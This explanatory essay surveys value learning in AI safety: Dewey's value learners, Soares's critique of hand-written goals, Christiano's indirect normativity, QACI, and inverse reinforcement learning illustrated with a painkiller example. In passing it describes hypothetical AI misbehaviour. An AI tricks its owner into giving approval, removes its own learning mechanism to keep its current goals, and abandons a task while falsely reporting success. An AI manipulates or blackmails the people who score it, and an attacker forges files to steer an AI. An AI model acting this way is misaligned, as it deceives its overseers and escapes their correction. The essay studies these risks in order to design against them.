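# Whether a formally specified AI can learn human values without human-style reasoning

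## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that aims to build an AI that finds out from evidence what it should pursue, instead of receiving the full list from its programmers. In some proposals, the programmers write the goal as a mathematical object, with a definition like "whatever these people value", and the machine works out the content by general-purpose inference and planning. This section calls such a machine a formally specified agent. Humans also learn what others value, but they do so with shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, the ability to stop and philosophise, their own experience of pain, and the human concepts they grew up with. Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary for learning human values.

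Suppose a household AI offers a woman with chronic back pain a painkiller every evening, and she refuses it on about eight evenings in ten. The AI might ask what she values, and also whether her pain is bad. These are different questions, since someone could know all her preferences and still wonder whether her pain is bad.

### A goal, a prior and a rule for choosing

The goal of a formally specified agent is usually a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each way the world might go. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes this from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises only the reward it expects to receive and may take control of its own reward signal. A utility function over states of affairs values outcomes in the world rather than a signal inside the machine.

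Programmers who do not know the right utility function can supply a prior instead: a set of candidate functions, each with a probability that holds before any evidence comes in. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents of this type under the name "value learners". As *Value learners and wireheading* explains the rule, the agent runs through every possible future history of its own observations and actions. It weighs each history by the chance of bringing it about, and scores it by the candidate functions as they would stand if that history came to pass. In symbols, with *e* for the evidence so far, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

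Σ_h P(h | e, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where *h* ranges over histories and *U* over candidate utility functions.

In a one-step example with invented numbers, the household AI starts with even odds between two candidates. Under the first, the woman cares more about a clear head than about relief and refuses the tablet eight times in ten. Under the second, she cares more about relief and refuses one time in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of what actually happened under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After a single refusal, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the clear-head candidate, and its probability has risen from 1/2 to 8/9. Suppose that pressing the tablet on her is worth +10 if she cares more about relief and −4 if she cares more about a clear head, and that leaving her alone is worth 0. The refusal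 lowers the expected value of pressing from 3 to about −2.4, so the AI leaves her alone.

The programmer, not the AI, supplied the premise that refusals are informative about values, along with the figures of eight in ten and one in ten. Dewey says that value learners can learn any unknown utility function provided that the designers give them "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". Most of the difficulty in the subject lies in providing that idea.

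It also determines whether a value learner is any safer than a reinforcement learner. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an owner who keeps remarking that certain actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might care about hearing the word, and would then gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden, and tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. One commenter on the post objected that the owner's remark is what makes an example positive in the training data, so a clever learner could just as well extort it. The reply was that the remark makes an action a training example without making it an instance of what the AI is supposed to identify. That seems right, but only for an agent whose model already treats the word as a result of the action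 being good.

### Why researchers turned from writing values down to learning them

Dewey's rule does not require uncertainty about the goal, so programmers could in principle write only one utility function. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) explains why he expects this to fail.

One of Soares's examples is Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that acts to produce many of them. The highest-scoring action under that goal is to manufacture enormous numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares explains it by plotting outcomes along three axes, which are how many human-shaped objects appear happy, how large they are, and how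 much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience lies in a small region where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Hibbard's goal includes only the number of objects that appear happy, and that number is highest when the objects are tiny and have no moral worth. An optimiser will push the variables its goal omits to extreme values whenever this even slightly increases the variable its goal includes.

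Patches do not fix this. If the programmers forbid dolls, the system moves to the nearest route they have not forbidden, such as directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, because it is still maximising the count. The programmers also cannot rely on foreseeing the bad routes. Soares cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was set to evolve an oscillating circuit and produced a makeshift radio from the circuit board's printed tracks, which it used to pick up and amplify signals from nearby machines.

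He proposes a solution by analogy with vision. Nobody can write a formal criterion for a cat in a video stream, yet programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from labelled examples. Perhaps a system could learn to rate outcomes the same way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likened the general idea to how children learn values.

The analogy is only partly reassuring because, unlike a cat recogniser, an agent that acts while it learns has a reason to influence its future training data. If it currently gives high ratings to worlds full of dolls and predicts that more data would lower those ratings, its highest-rated action may be to remove its own learning mechanism. Labelled examples also leave out cases the labellers didn't think of, so a data set of happy people rated high and suffering people rated low may contain no dolls.

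Soares therefore considers a more ambitious design, in which the system builds a model of its operator, extracts the operator's preferences from the model and acts on them. The best-known technique is reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. He doubts that the versions available to him captured the whole problem. Suppose an operator asks the system to take a friend into hiding. The system could do so, or it could abandon the friend, report success and use what it saved to make the operator's life nicer. An operator who believes the report may prefer what they observe in the second case, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer that outcome.

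### The vocabulary of behaviour

Inferring goals from behaviour requires exact terms for behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) supply a convenient set in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as "severe pain, nine in the evening, tablet on the table". An action is something the person can do in a state, such as refusing the tablet. A policy gives an action for every state. If the policy is "accept when the pain is severe, otherwise refuse" and the pain is severe on two evenings in ten, an onlooker will see the person refuse on the other eight. A reward function gives a number, here between −1 and 1, to each pair of a state and an action. It might give 0.6 to refusing in mild pain and −0.2 to accepting in mild pain.

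Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the process that turns the reward function into the policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. A perfectly rational planner would turn the reward function just described into refusal whenever the pain is mild (leaving aside any later effects of the tablet). But a planner distorted by an exaggerated dread of addiction could produce the same refusals from a reward function that strongly favours relief, and an onlooker sees only the policy.

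The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A record of a million refusals in a row has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Kolmogorov complexity offers a way to choose a prior without knowing anything about the subject, by giving more probability to hypotheses with shorter programs. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. An object's complexity depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference is at most a constant, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

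### Four things "human-style reasoning" can mean

Someone who doubts that a formally specified agent could learn human values, because it does not reason as humans do, may have in mind any one of four things that the agent lacks.

Human-style reasoning may consist of the assumptions that people share when they read one another's minds. A neighbour who watches a woman reach for a tablet, wince and put it back will probably conclude that she wants relief and that something is stopping her. Other neighbours will tend to agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to produce this agreement. In their view, people must also share "normative assumptions", which are prior beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An agent that lacks these assumptions may still be able to infer values, because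 programmers could try to write some in. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes a similar approach by extending a Bayesian model of other minds to infer a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour.

The doubt may instead concern philosophical reflection. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with questions that are confusing or that they have no other established method for answering. One such question is whether a preference that the woman formed out of fear counts as her preference. Observing more of her evenings would not obviously settle this, and two people with identical data could go on arguing about it.

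Felt experience is a separate matter. An agent could have every measurement of the woman's nerves and predict every wince without ever having felt pain. On some views, it would lack the knowledge that makes pain seem important to those who have felt it. Others think an agent can predict her choices without the feeling, and nothing in Dewey's rule seems to require it.

A learner may also lack fluency in human concepts. Soares illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to make diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Later the agent adopts a better physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It may then find no carbon atoms in its model and become indifferent between nearly all outcomes. Concepts such as "pain" and "relief" could presumably go missing in the same way. Soares also imagines a learner that spends a week asking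 its operators about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking people need brains, the operators have lost interest. Present AI systems start differently. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that training on a vast amount of human writing plausibly gives them many quite human-like representations, including, early on, an understanding of "helpfulness" and "honesty".

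An agent can have some of these and lack others. A system trained on human text may use the word "pain" correctly even though nobody can tell whether it feels anything, and many people are good at working out what their friends think and feel without having any interest in philosophy.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Asking whether the agent can represent what the woman values means asking whether it can form a true description of her, such as "she would give up some relief to keep a clear head". What she values is a fact about her, like her blood pressure, even if it is much harder to measure.

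One question is whether the agent can itself reach a normative conclusion, meaning a claim about what is good, bad or to be done. "Her pain is bad" is a normative claim, whereas "she believes that her pain is bad" and "nearly everyone believes that her pain is bad" only describe what people believe. Many philosophers since Hume have held that no set of facts about what *is* implies an *ought* without some further premise. Philosophers also disagree about whether there is anything for the agent to discover. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and their opponents deny it.

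Whether an agent will act on what it has learned or concluded is a separate question, because it can understand what its maker intended and be completely indifferent to it. Soares compares this to humans, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

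It is easy to slide from asking whether an AI understands human values to asking whether it would act on them. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It's website about the dangers of superintelligence, gives a familiar example of a bad argument for building superintelligence quickly: sufficiently smart AIs would be conscious, so they would care about pain and pleasure, and they would be smart enough to truly understand the pain of others, so they would inevitably care about others. The last step assumes that an AI that represents someone's pain will act on it. A good argument might fill that gap, but it would have to explain why the AI would be motivated to act, and greater intelligence alone does not explain that.

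In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide the alignment problem in a related way. Their normative problem is which values people should align AI systems with, and their technical problem is how to ensure that the systems act on the intended values. This divides the work of the humans who build AI, but leaves open whether the AI itself could answer the normative part.

How much the three questions matter depends on the AI's goal. If the household AI's goal is "bring about whatever this woman values", and the programmers have defined that correctly, it can learn what to do by learning what she values. It never has to decide whether her pain is bad, though it might still face something close to a normative question if she does not know what she wants, or if the definition refers to what she would want after more thought. An AI with the goal "do what is good" has to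 answer the normative question before it can do anything for her. An AI with the goal of counting grains of sand would keep counting even if it could describe her values perfectly and agreed that her pain is bad, assuming that kind of agreement can exist without motivation.

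## Defining the goal by what a human would conclude after reflection

If a household AI's goal is to bring about whatever a woman values, it has a problem if she does not know what she values. Its programmers could instead define the goal as bringing about what she would conclude she values if she could think it over for as long as she liked. The AI would then have to estimate the conclusion that her own thinking would reach.

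Defining the goal by what a human would conclude after reflection is probably the best answer to the worry that a formally specified agent does not reason as humans do. The agent needs no experience of pain or talent for philosophy, because its goal refers to a person who has both. It only has to predict her conclusions, and general-purpose inference is designed for prediction. She, rather than the programmers, can decide whether a preference she formed out of fear counts and whether moral realism is true, and she can also correct the programmers' mistakes. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, which concerns June Ku's definition of human values, liked Paul Christiano's 2012 definition, which takes this approach, because it takes fewer positions on what morality is.

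Nobody has to be able to calculate her conclusion, either. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post mostly critical of the idea, compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate that number, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the integers in that range is prime. An AI might similarly know enough about her conclusion to act on it without working it out in full.

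### Christiano's 2012 definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a goal by describing a process that would determine its content. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a precise definition. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

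The definition has to pick out a particular person without using the word "person". In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano describes the method as putting a human in a box, recording what goes in and what comes out, and taking the simplest model that fits the record. If the inputs are x₁, x₂, … and the person's responses are y₁, y₂, …, then

H = the shortest program p such that p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

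A program that merely stored the responses would be about as long as the record. The hope is that, with enough data, the shortest program works the way the person's brain does, and therefore also gives her responses to inputs that nobody tried. Christiano argues that the fragility of minds helps, even though it might seem to make a slightly wrong model useless, because such a model makes bad predictions and the data quickly rule it out.

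The next ingredient, T, is an imaginary setting in which H has a computer with unlimited power. The computer could be formally specified as a Turing machine with an input tape, or as the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. In the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal, Christiano expects that a person's first projects there would include building an extremely pleasant place to work and creating colleagues, perhaps by copying herself or by simulating whole worlds like Earth and taking people from them. An infinite loop could hang the computer, so that the definition returned nothing. Stopping every program after a fixed time, such as a million years, would prevent this, but it would also rule out longer programs that she will eventually want to run.

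When she and her colleagues finish, the process returns a number between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to make this number, U, as high as possible.

U is a number with no input, although several readers expected a utility function that could score any possible world. Trying to raise U makes sense, even though mathematics has already fixed its value, because the people inside the definition can simulate the AI and the world it acts in. They might work out what the AI does on Earth, judge the result and return their judgement as U. If the AI's way of making decisions leads it to protect people, the simulated AI protects people too, and U is high. So the AI has a reason to do what the people inside the definition would want, although it has no physical contact with them. They could also reserve high scores for an AI that replaced itself with a better kind of agent.

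Only an agent with a suitable decision theory would reason like this. Updateless decision theory, which Christiano had in mind, tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. An agent that considered only the physical effects of its actions would treat U as a constant and have no reason to prefer one action to another. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues more generally that people who want a machine to find the right decision theory must already trust it to make that decision.

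In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano tries to leave more of this to the reflection. He begins with a utility function over worlds:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

To use it, the AI needs a probability for each world and an account of what it means for an action to bring a world about. He replaces it with a function over actions:

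U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealized process of reflection

The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′, and the person settles the questions about probability and decision theory while she reflects. She now has to foresee the consequences of each action, but only as well as the AI can, because a benefit that the AI cannot anticipate could not have guided its choice anyway.

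### QACI

A more recent proposal, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), also scores actions but does not use a model of anyone's brain. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed it at Orthogonal, an organisation that does theoretical research on AI alignment. Someone stores a file containing a question on a real computer, and a person later saves a file containing an answer. The AI's goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained something else.

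Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, build the definition from the bottom up:

1. The definition ranges over every universe that a program could generate, and it gives more weight to universes with simpler descriptions. To find ours, it looks for two very large files, one that the researchers make before the question and one that they make after it but before they launch the AI. These would probably include an explanation of the whole plan, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model.
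2. Within a universe, it searches for pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the question file and everything else, and the other puts the two back together. Simple, fast pairs get more weight.
3. The second program reassembles the world with a new question of exactly the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" followed by zeros.
4. The laws of physics carry this altered world forward until it contains an answer file with the right signature, a long string that marks the answer as genuine.
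5. The definition reads the answer as a piece of mathematics. If it evaluates to a function that gives a number to each action open to the AI, that function becomes one of the candidates. The definition combines the candidates, possibly by averaging them, and the AI takes an action that it expects to score well.

The AI acts once, and an ordinary person at a desk answers the question. She would not have to solve ethics in one sitting, because her answer can be a formula that sends new questions to other copies of the interval. Orthogonal's index of its posts, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, accordingly lists QACI as a way to implement a long reflection.

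Orthogonal argues that files are much easier to point to than values, or even than diamonds. An AI that revises its model of physics may lose track of what "diamond" meant, as in Soares's example, but a string of bits is the same string under any physics. The difficulty is then in finding the file. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that a method that extracts the file from one world will return garbage from most others, and the hope is that the correct methods agree often enough to outweigh the noise.

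An example with invented numbers shows when this would work. Suppose the correct ways of locating the files carry 60% of the weight and score action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.2. The garbage carries the other 40% and scores both actions at 0.5 on average. A then gets 0.74 and B gets 0.32, so the garbage doesn't change which action wins. But suppose an attacker has planted false copies of the files that carry the 40% instead, and they score A at 0 and B at 1. A then wins by only 0.54 to 0.52, and an attacker with slightly more weight would decide what the AI does. To stop attackers from generating their own copies of the files, Leake and Persson give preference to the matching world-states closest in time. They also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective.

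They say most of the formalization's critical details are filled in, but some important parts are placeholders. The function that generates signatures has to take too much computation for the AI to compute "in any way", even with superintelligent tricks, but little enough for the researchers to run it. They suggest that it might need a quantum computer while the AI has only a classical one. Their mathematics also assumes the AI itself, a system that takes any formal goal and returns actions that pursue it. Orthogonal treats designing that system as the other half of the plan.

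### Whether the agent could reason about the definition

Both proposals assume that an AI can form sensible beliefs about the result of a computation far too long to run. Christiano argues that this is possible because people can already do it. Nobody can calculate U, yet anyone who understands the definition can be fairly confident that torturing people would lower it. An AI that can do any reasoning humans can do would be confident of this too.

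Wei Dai doubted that an AI capable of gaining power would necessarily be able to reason about so abstract a definition. A comment on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* illustrates this doubt with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the programmers give the AI only a hash of the brain data, and the definition of H begins with a brute-force search for data that match it. The definition still picks out the same person, and the programmers can still tell that torture would score badly. An AI that has only the formula cannot tell this unless it can break the hash, so it may not be able to do all the reasoning that the programmers can.

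The reply was that the AI could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and either imitate their methods or ask them. The objector answered that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and might have to build one with little more computing power than it takes to emulate a brain. It is also unclear what the AI would ask, since nobody can translate "torture" into the terms of the formula.

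The hash example seems to show that the formula alone is not enough. It is a weaker objection if the AI also has evidence about where the formula came from, because the AI could then reason, as the programmers do, that the string came from a scan of a human and that humans object to torture. This reasoning infers a mathematical fact from physical evidence, a step Christiano himself called "sketchy". The files in QACI supply this kind of evidence, since they include an explanation of the plan and a large amount of human writing, but they don't show that a given AI would use it properly.

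An AI with this kind of goal might also do harm before it understands the goal. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Wei Dai points out that designs like Christiano's seem to need superhuman power before they can solve any philosophical problems. Nobody could test such a system safely, and it is unclear why it would not cause a disaster in the meantime. For instance, it might turn everything within reach into computers to work out U. A commenter on Christiano's proposal was not very worried about this, because an AI clever enough to see that its goal calls for taking over the world could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. The commenter thought it more likely that the AI would do nothing at all with a realistic amount of computing power.

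One reply to Wei Dai was that the parts can be tested separately. Researchers could check that the AI correctly evaluates simple programs they understand, and they could study the simulated people once brain emulation exists. This helps with ordinary bugs but does less for the worry about the interim, because an AI that evaluates small programs correctly may still behave badly while working on one it cannot finish. Waiting for brain emulation is also a problem, since high-fidelity emulations may well arrive after powerful AI.

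Christiano later granted the basic concern and added a smaller one, that the hypothetical people would live in circumstances very unlike those of real people and might therefore reach bad conclusions. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell the truth about what it knows when its overseers cannot check. The report includes a new definition of utility that depends only on questions a powerful AI should find fairly easy.

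In this version, a person today considers the people who might exist a little later, in futures where the AI is protecting them, and delegates the decision to one of them. That person delegates to somebody later still, and so on until someone at the end of the chain says what should happen. Nobody in the chain uses an infinite computer. The AI has to predict what people similar to the real ones would say. It also has to predict the future, which any AI that seeks power must be able to do.

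Wei Dai objected that the person at the end of the chain might live in a world that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can gain power by predicting only the likely futures, so it may be bad at predicting her. Christiano's answer was to delegate only to people very similar to, and ideally indistinguishable from, those who will actually exist. He also wanted each of them to say only what they want for their own future, without evaluating other worlds. If the AI finds that it could have given them what they want better in a different future, it aims for that future instead.

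That arrangement gives people a reason to lie. Someone who realises that things went wrong years ago may keep quiet, because a truthful report would lead the AI to choose a future in which she never exists. Christiano said it was not clear how to handle this, though he thought many rival definitions had a worse form of the problem. The new definition also relies on getting honest answers from the AI, the problem the ARC report set out to solve. The new definition still does better on Wei Dai's point, because predicting what recognisable people would say is a much more ordinary task than reasoning about U.

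### Whether the agent could influence the person

The hypothetical people in Christiano's definition can look at the AI, which may let it influence them. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* worried that the AI would use this influence to make them choose a standard that is easy to satisfy. For example, the AI might commit to behaving well only if they adopt a lenient standard, and they would discover this commitment when they simulated the AI. The commenter thought at first that this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

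The reply was that the AI has no influence on people who do not look at it. The process should start with no input and return its result blindly, and nobody inside should run the AI, just as they should not run any other dangerous program. The commenter accepted this. But Christiano's number depends on the AI's behaviour only if somebody inside the definition eventually examines that behaviour. The people inside should choose the standard before they examine the AI, so that the AI can affect its score but not the people who decide how to score it. The definition does not enforce that order, so they have to be careful enough to follow it or clever enough to know when they can safely depart from it.

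Another comment describes the scheme as a trade. The AI controls our world but cares only about a number set by people in a hypothetical world, who care about our world but cannot affect it. They give the AI a high number in return for making our world good. If the proposal works this way, threats are possible as well as offers. *an argument against indirect normativity* mentions an argument of this type, deliberately leaves out the details, and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious. One reply was that blackmail is a danger for any AI with this kind of decision theory, however its programmers define its goal. That seems fair, but it means Christiano's definition depends on a theory of bargaining that nobody had worked out.

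QACI is less exposed to this problem. The person who answers the question does not need to simulate the AI to return a scoring of actions, and the signature is meant to stop the AI, or one of the extraction programs, from forging an answer. The person answering could still decide to simulate the AI, which would bring back the same problem.

### Whether the right person would reach the right conclusion

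Even an AI that understood the definition perfectly would do only what the hypothetical person concluded, and that person has a difficult job. As one critic of Christiano's proposal put it, she has to create a productive community from nothing while preventing everyone's values, including her own, from drifting. With unlimited computing power, she could also make herself an attractive companion and put off the work for ever. Christiano noted that once she finds herself with an infinitely powerful computer, she will realise that her situation is hypothetical, and this may change her views about whether hypothetical people matter. Another commenter pointed out that if her real values are partly selfish, she may tell the AI to look after the simulated people instead of the living ones.

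*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the definition hides moral judgements in technical choices. The programmers have to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings, for how long, and whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. These choices hardly matter if most careful people would eventually reach the same conclusions. Otherwise, the programmers have settled a large part of ethics by making them, and the AI has no way to correct those choices, because its goal is whatever the definition returns.

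*extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano formalized only the delegation and left the simulated people to work out all the details of how to extrapolate someone's values. He would presumably agree, since he aimed to delegate the philosophy. The post favors identifying the decision procedure in the human brain, idealizing it by its own standards and giving the result to the AI. Ku and Vanessa Kosoy have each proposed formal definitions that also try to extract values directly, without simulating a long reflection.

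## Reading values from brains and behaviour with a formal theory of mind

An AI can extract a person's values directly from their brain or behaviour only if programmers can write down how people understand one another. A neighbour who guesses why a woman refuses a painkiller must be using some method, even if it seems like intuition and the neighbour can't describe it. A machine that used the same method would not need the intuition.

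Dewey's value learner weighs candidate utility functions by the evidence. Its search through every possible future would take far more computing power than any real machine has, and even with that power it would need a way to get probabilities from evidence. Bayes' rule provides one once somebody specifies a prior and a likelihood, P(e | U), the chance that a person with utility function *U* would behave as the observed person did. A formal theory of mind could supply that likelihood.

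### Inferring rewards from imperfect choices

The most common theory is the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often and make random errors. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from people's choices between their outputs, calls it the standard model of human decision-making. In state *s*, the person takes action *a* with probability

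P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect from the action, including any that comes later. The inverse temperature, β, measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. She makes more errors when the options are nearly equal than when one is much better.

An observer multiplies these probabilities together to get the likelihood of a whole record of behaviour, as in *Showing versus Doing*, then uses Bayes' rule to find a probability for each candidate reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. A reward function may also carry over to new situations. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions self-driving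 cars that use costs inferred from expert demonstrations to drive in places they have never seen.

These methods run on real computers. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for example, estimates Q with 100 rounds of a standard calculation and allows for people whose rewards differ. But the designers have to specify much of the problem in advance. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they give the learner everything about the decision problem except the reward and possibly the effects of actions. That means someone must first define the actions, such as "refusing a tablet", and the states, such as "severe pain".

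How much this matters is easy to see with the painkiller. Suppose the woman refuses it on exactly 80% of evenings, and set β to 1. Then

exp(Q_refuse − Q_take) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Q_refuse − Q_take = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If refusing the tablet is worth 0, taking it is worth −1.39. An AI that models relief as the tablet's only effect has to conclude that relief is bad for her.

Suppose instead that relief is worth +2 to her, but she sees a 0.34 probability of a harm worth −10, such as addiction. Taking the tablet is then worth 2 − 0.34 × 10 = −1.4, so she still refuses on about 80% of evenings, even though she now wants relief. If the probability is 0.3386, the refusal rate is exactly the same in both cases, and no number of evenings would tell them apart. Behaviour also fixes only the product of β and the difference in value, so the same refusals would fit a β twice as large and a difference half as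 large, 0.69.

This looks bad for reward inference, but I think it mostly shows that the model left out her beliefs.

A neighbour who had seen only the refusals, and knew nothing about tablets or addiction, would do no better. Once her beliefs are in the model, the AI can look for evidence that separates the two cases. Suppose a doctor she trusts tells her that the chance of harm is only 1%. If relief is worth +2 to her, taking the tablet is now worth 1.9, and she will accept it on about 87% of evenings. If she dislikes relief, she will still accept it on 20%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that she wants relief by more than four, so three in a row would take even odds to about 80 to 1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that seeks evidence in a similar way, choosing the starting situation for the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty as much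 as possible.

The test works only if her fear depends on the probability of harm. If she still feels dread after the good news, the test can't distinguish her from someone who dislikes relief.

### Values that explain other values

Even an AI that interpreted every action correctly would learn only about the values that people get a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had to run away from one. Statistics about other people can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands someone will like. They work less well for highly personal situations, and not at all for catastrophes that have never happened. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more powerful, because it can then bring about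 more outcomes that nobody has reacted to before.

People manage this surprisingly well. De Font-Reaulx does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health. In his view, people want most things for the sake of other things, so an AI can infer values from other values in the same way that it infers them from actions. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

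V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i)

Here r(o) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and the *x_i* are the other outcomes that she thinks *o* affects. Leaving aside some refinements about causation, the impact on an outcome *x* is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(¬x)·P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)·P(¬x | ¬o)]

where the probabilities are the person's own and ¬ means "not".

His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. With invented numbers, suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 5%. The impact is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. If she finds being vaccinated slightly unpleasant in itself, worth −1, the total value is 1.5 and she gets the injection. If she thought she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would stay at home. Working backwards, an AI that sees her get the injection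 and knows what she believes about it can conclude that she wants to avoid the flu. An AI using ordinary reward inference might conclude instead that she finds vaccination rewarding, and would then have no reason to expect her to avoid a coughing colleague.

The same formula describes the painkiller. The tablet has no value in itself. Its impact on relief is +2 and its impact on harm is −3.4, for a total of −1.4. An AI that keeps these terms separate can predict that she would welcome a heating pad.

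De Font-Reaulx makes a good case that value learners should represent why people want things. But his method needs to start from some of a person's values and beliefs, and he doesn't specify how much computing power it would take. It also doesn't supply the r(o) terms. He can predict how Macron's cousin feels about scorpions because he is a person himself and already knows that people value their health. If someone values many things for their own sake, perhaps including the preservation of the tiger, the AI will have to learn each of them separately. He also leaves open what the AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and would otherwise quit.

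### Values as concepts that carry feelings

A dread of tablets that no statistic can change is hard to express in a formula about probabilities. It fits better into the definition of values that Sotala (2016) proposed in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, after arguing that preferences are a poor guide to values. He cites an experiment in which children point to either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five anyway. An AI that treated this as a preference would conclude that they want fewer treats.

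Preferences also come without reasons, which makes them hard to apply to new circumstances. American law traditionally held that landowners owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. Someone who knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have inferred that the change would seem acceptable.

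His own definition comes from reinforcement learning, where a state's value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. He suggests that the brain estimates something similar and stores at least part of the estimate as positive or negative feelings about concepts. On this view, human values are concepts that group situations where a person has received rewards, and that the person has come to value for their own sake.

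Some evidence fits this definition. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but rats short of salt start to want and like them, as we would expect if the feeling tracks what is currently good for the rat. Someone who was attacked on a particular street may come to fear even the thought of walking there, much as a learning algorithm passes a bad result back to the states that led to it. These observations make the definition plausible, although other theories of emotion could presumably explain them too.

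An AI using Sotala's definition would learn what the woman experiences as rewarding or punishing, then map her concepts and the feelings she attaches to them. It might find that she feels good about "relief" and bad about "pills", and so explain her refusals without concluding that she likes pain. Where her feelings conflict, it would predict which side she would settle on if she considered each in turn until one felt right. It would also judge its own actions by her existing values, so it could not alter her mind to make her easier to please unless she would approve of that.

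Sotala admits that the theory is not specific enough to make new predictions, and that it does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He focuses on what people like rather than what they want, because the two can differ, but calls this choice a preliminary conjecture. The order in which someone thinks about her dilemmas might also change the values she ends up with. He leaves much of the work of finding a person's sources of reward to the AI, without specifying how much data or computation it can use.

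### Finding the decision algorithm in a brain

June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, is much more exact and makes much larger assumptions. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes the AI has unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The goal is a program in setlX, a programming language based on set theory.

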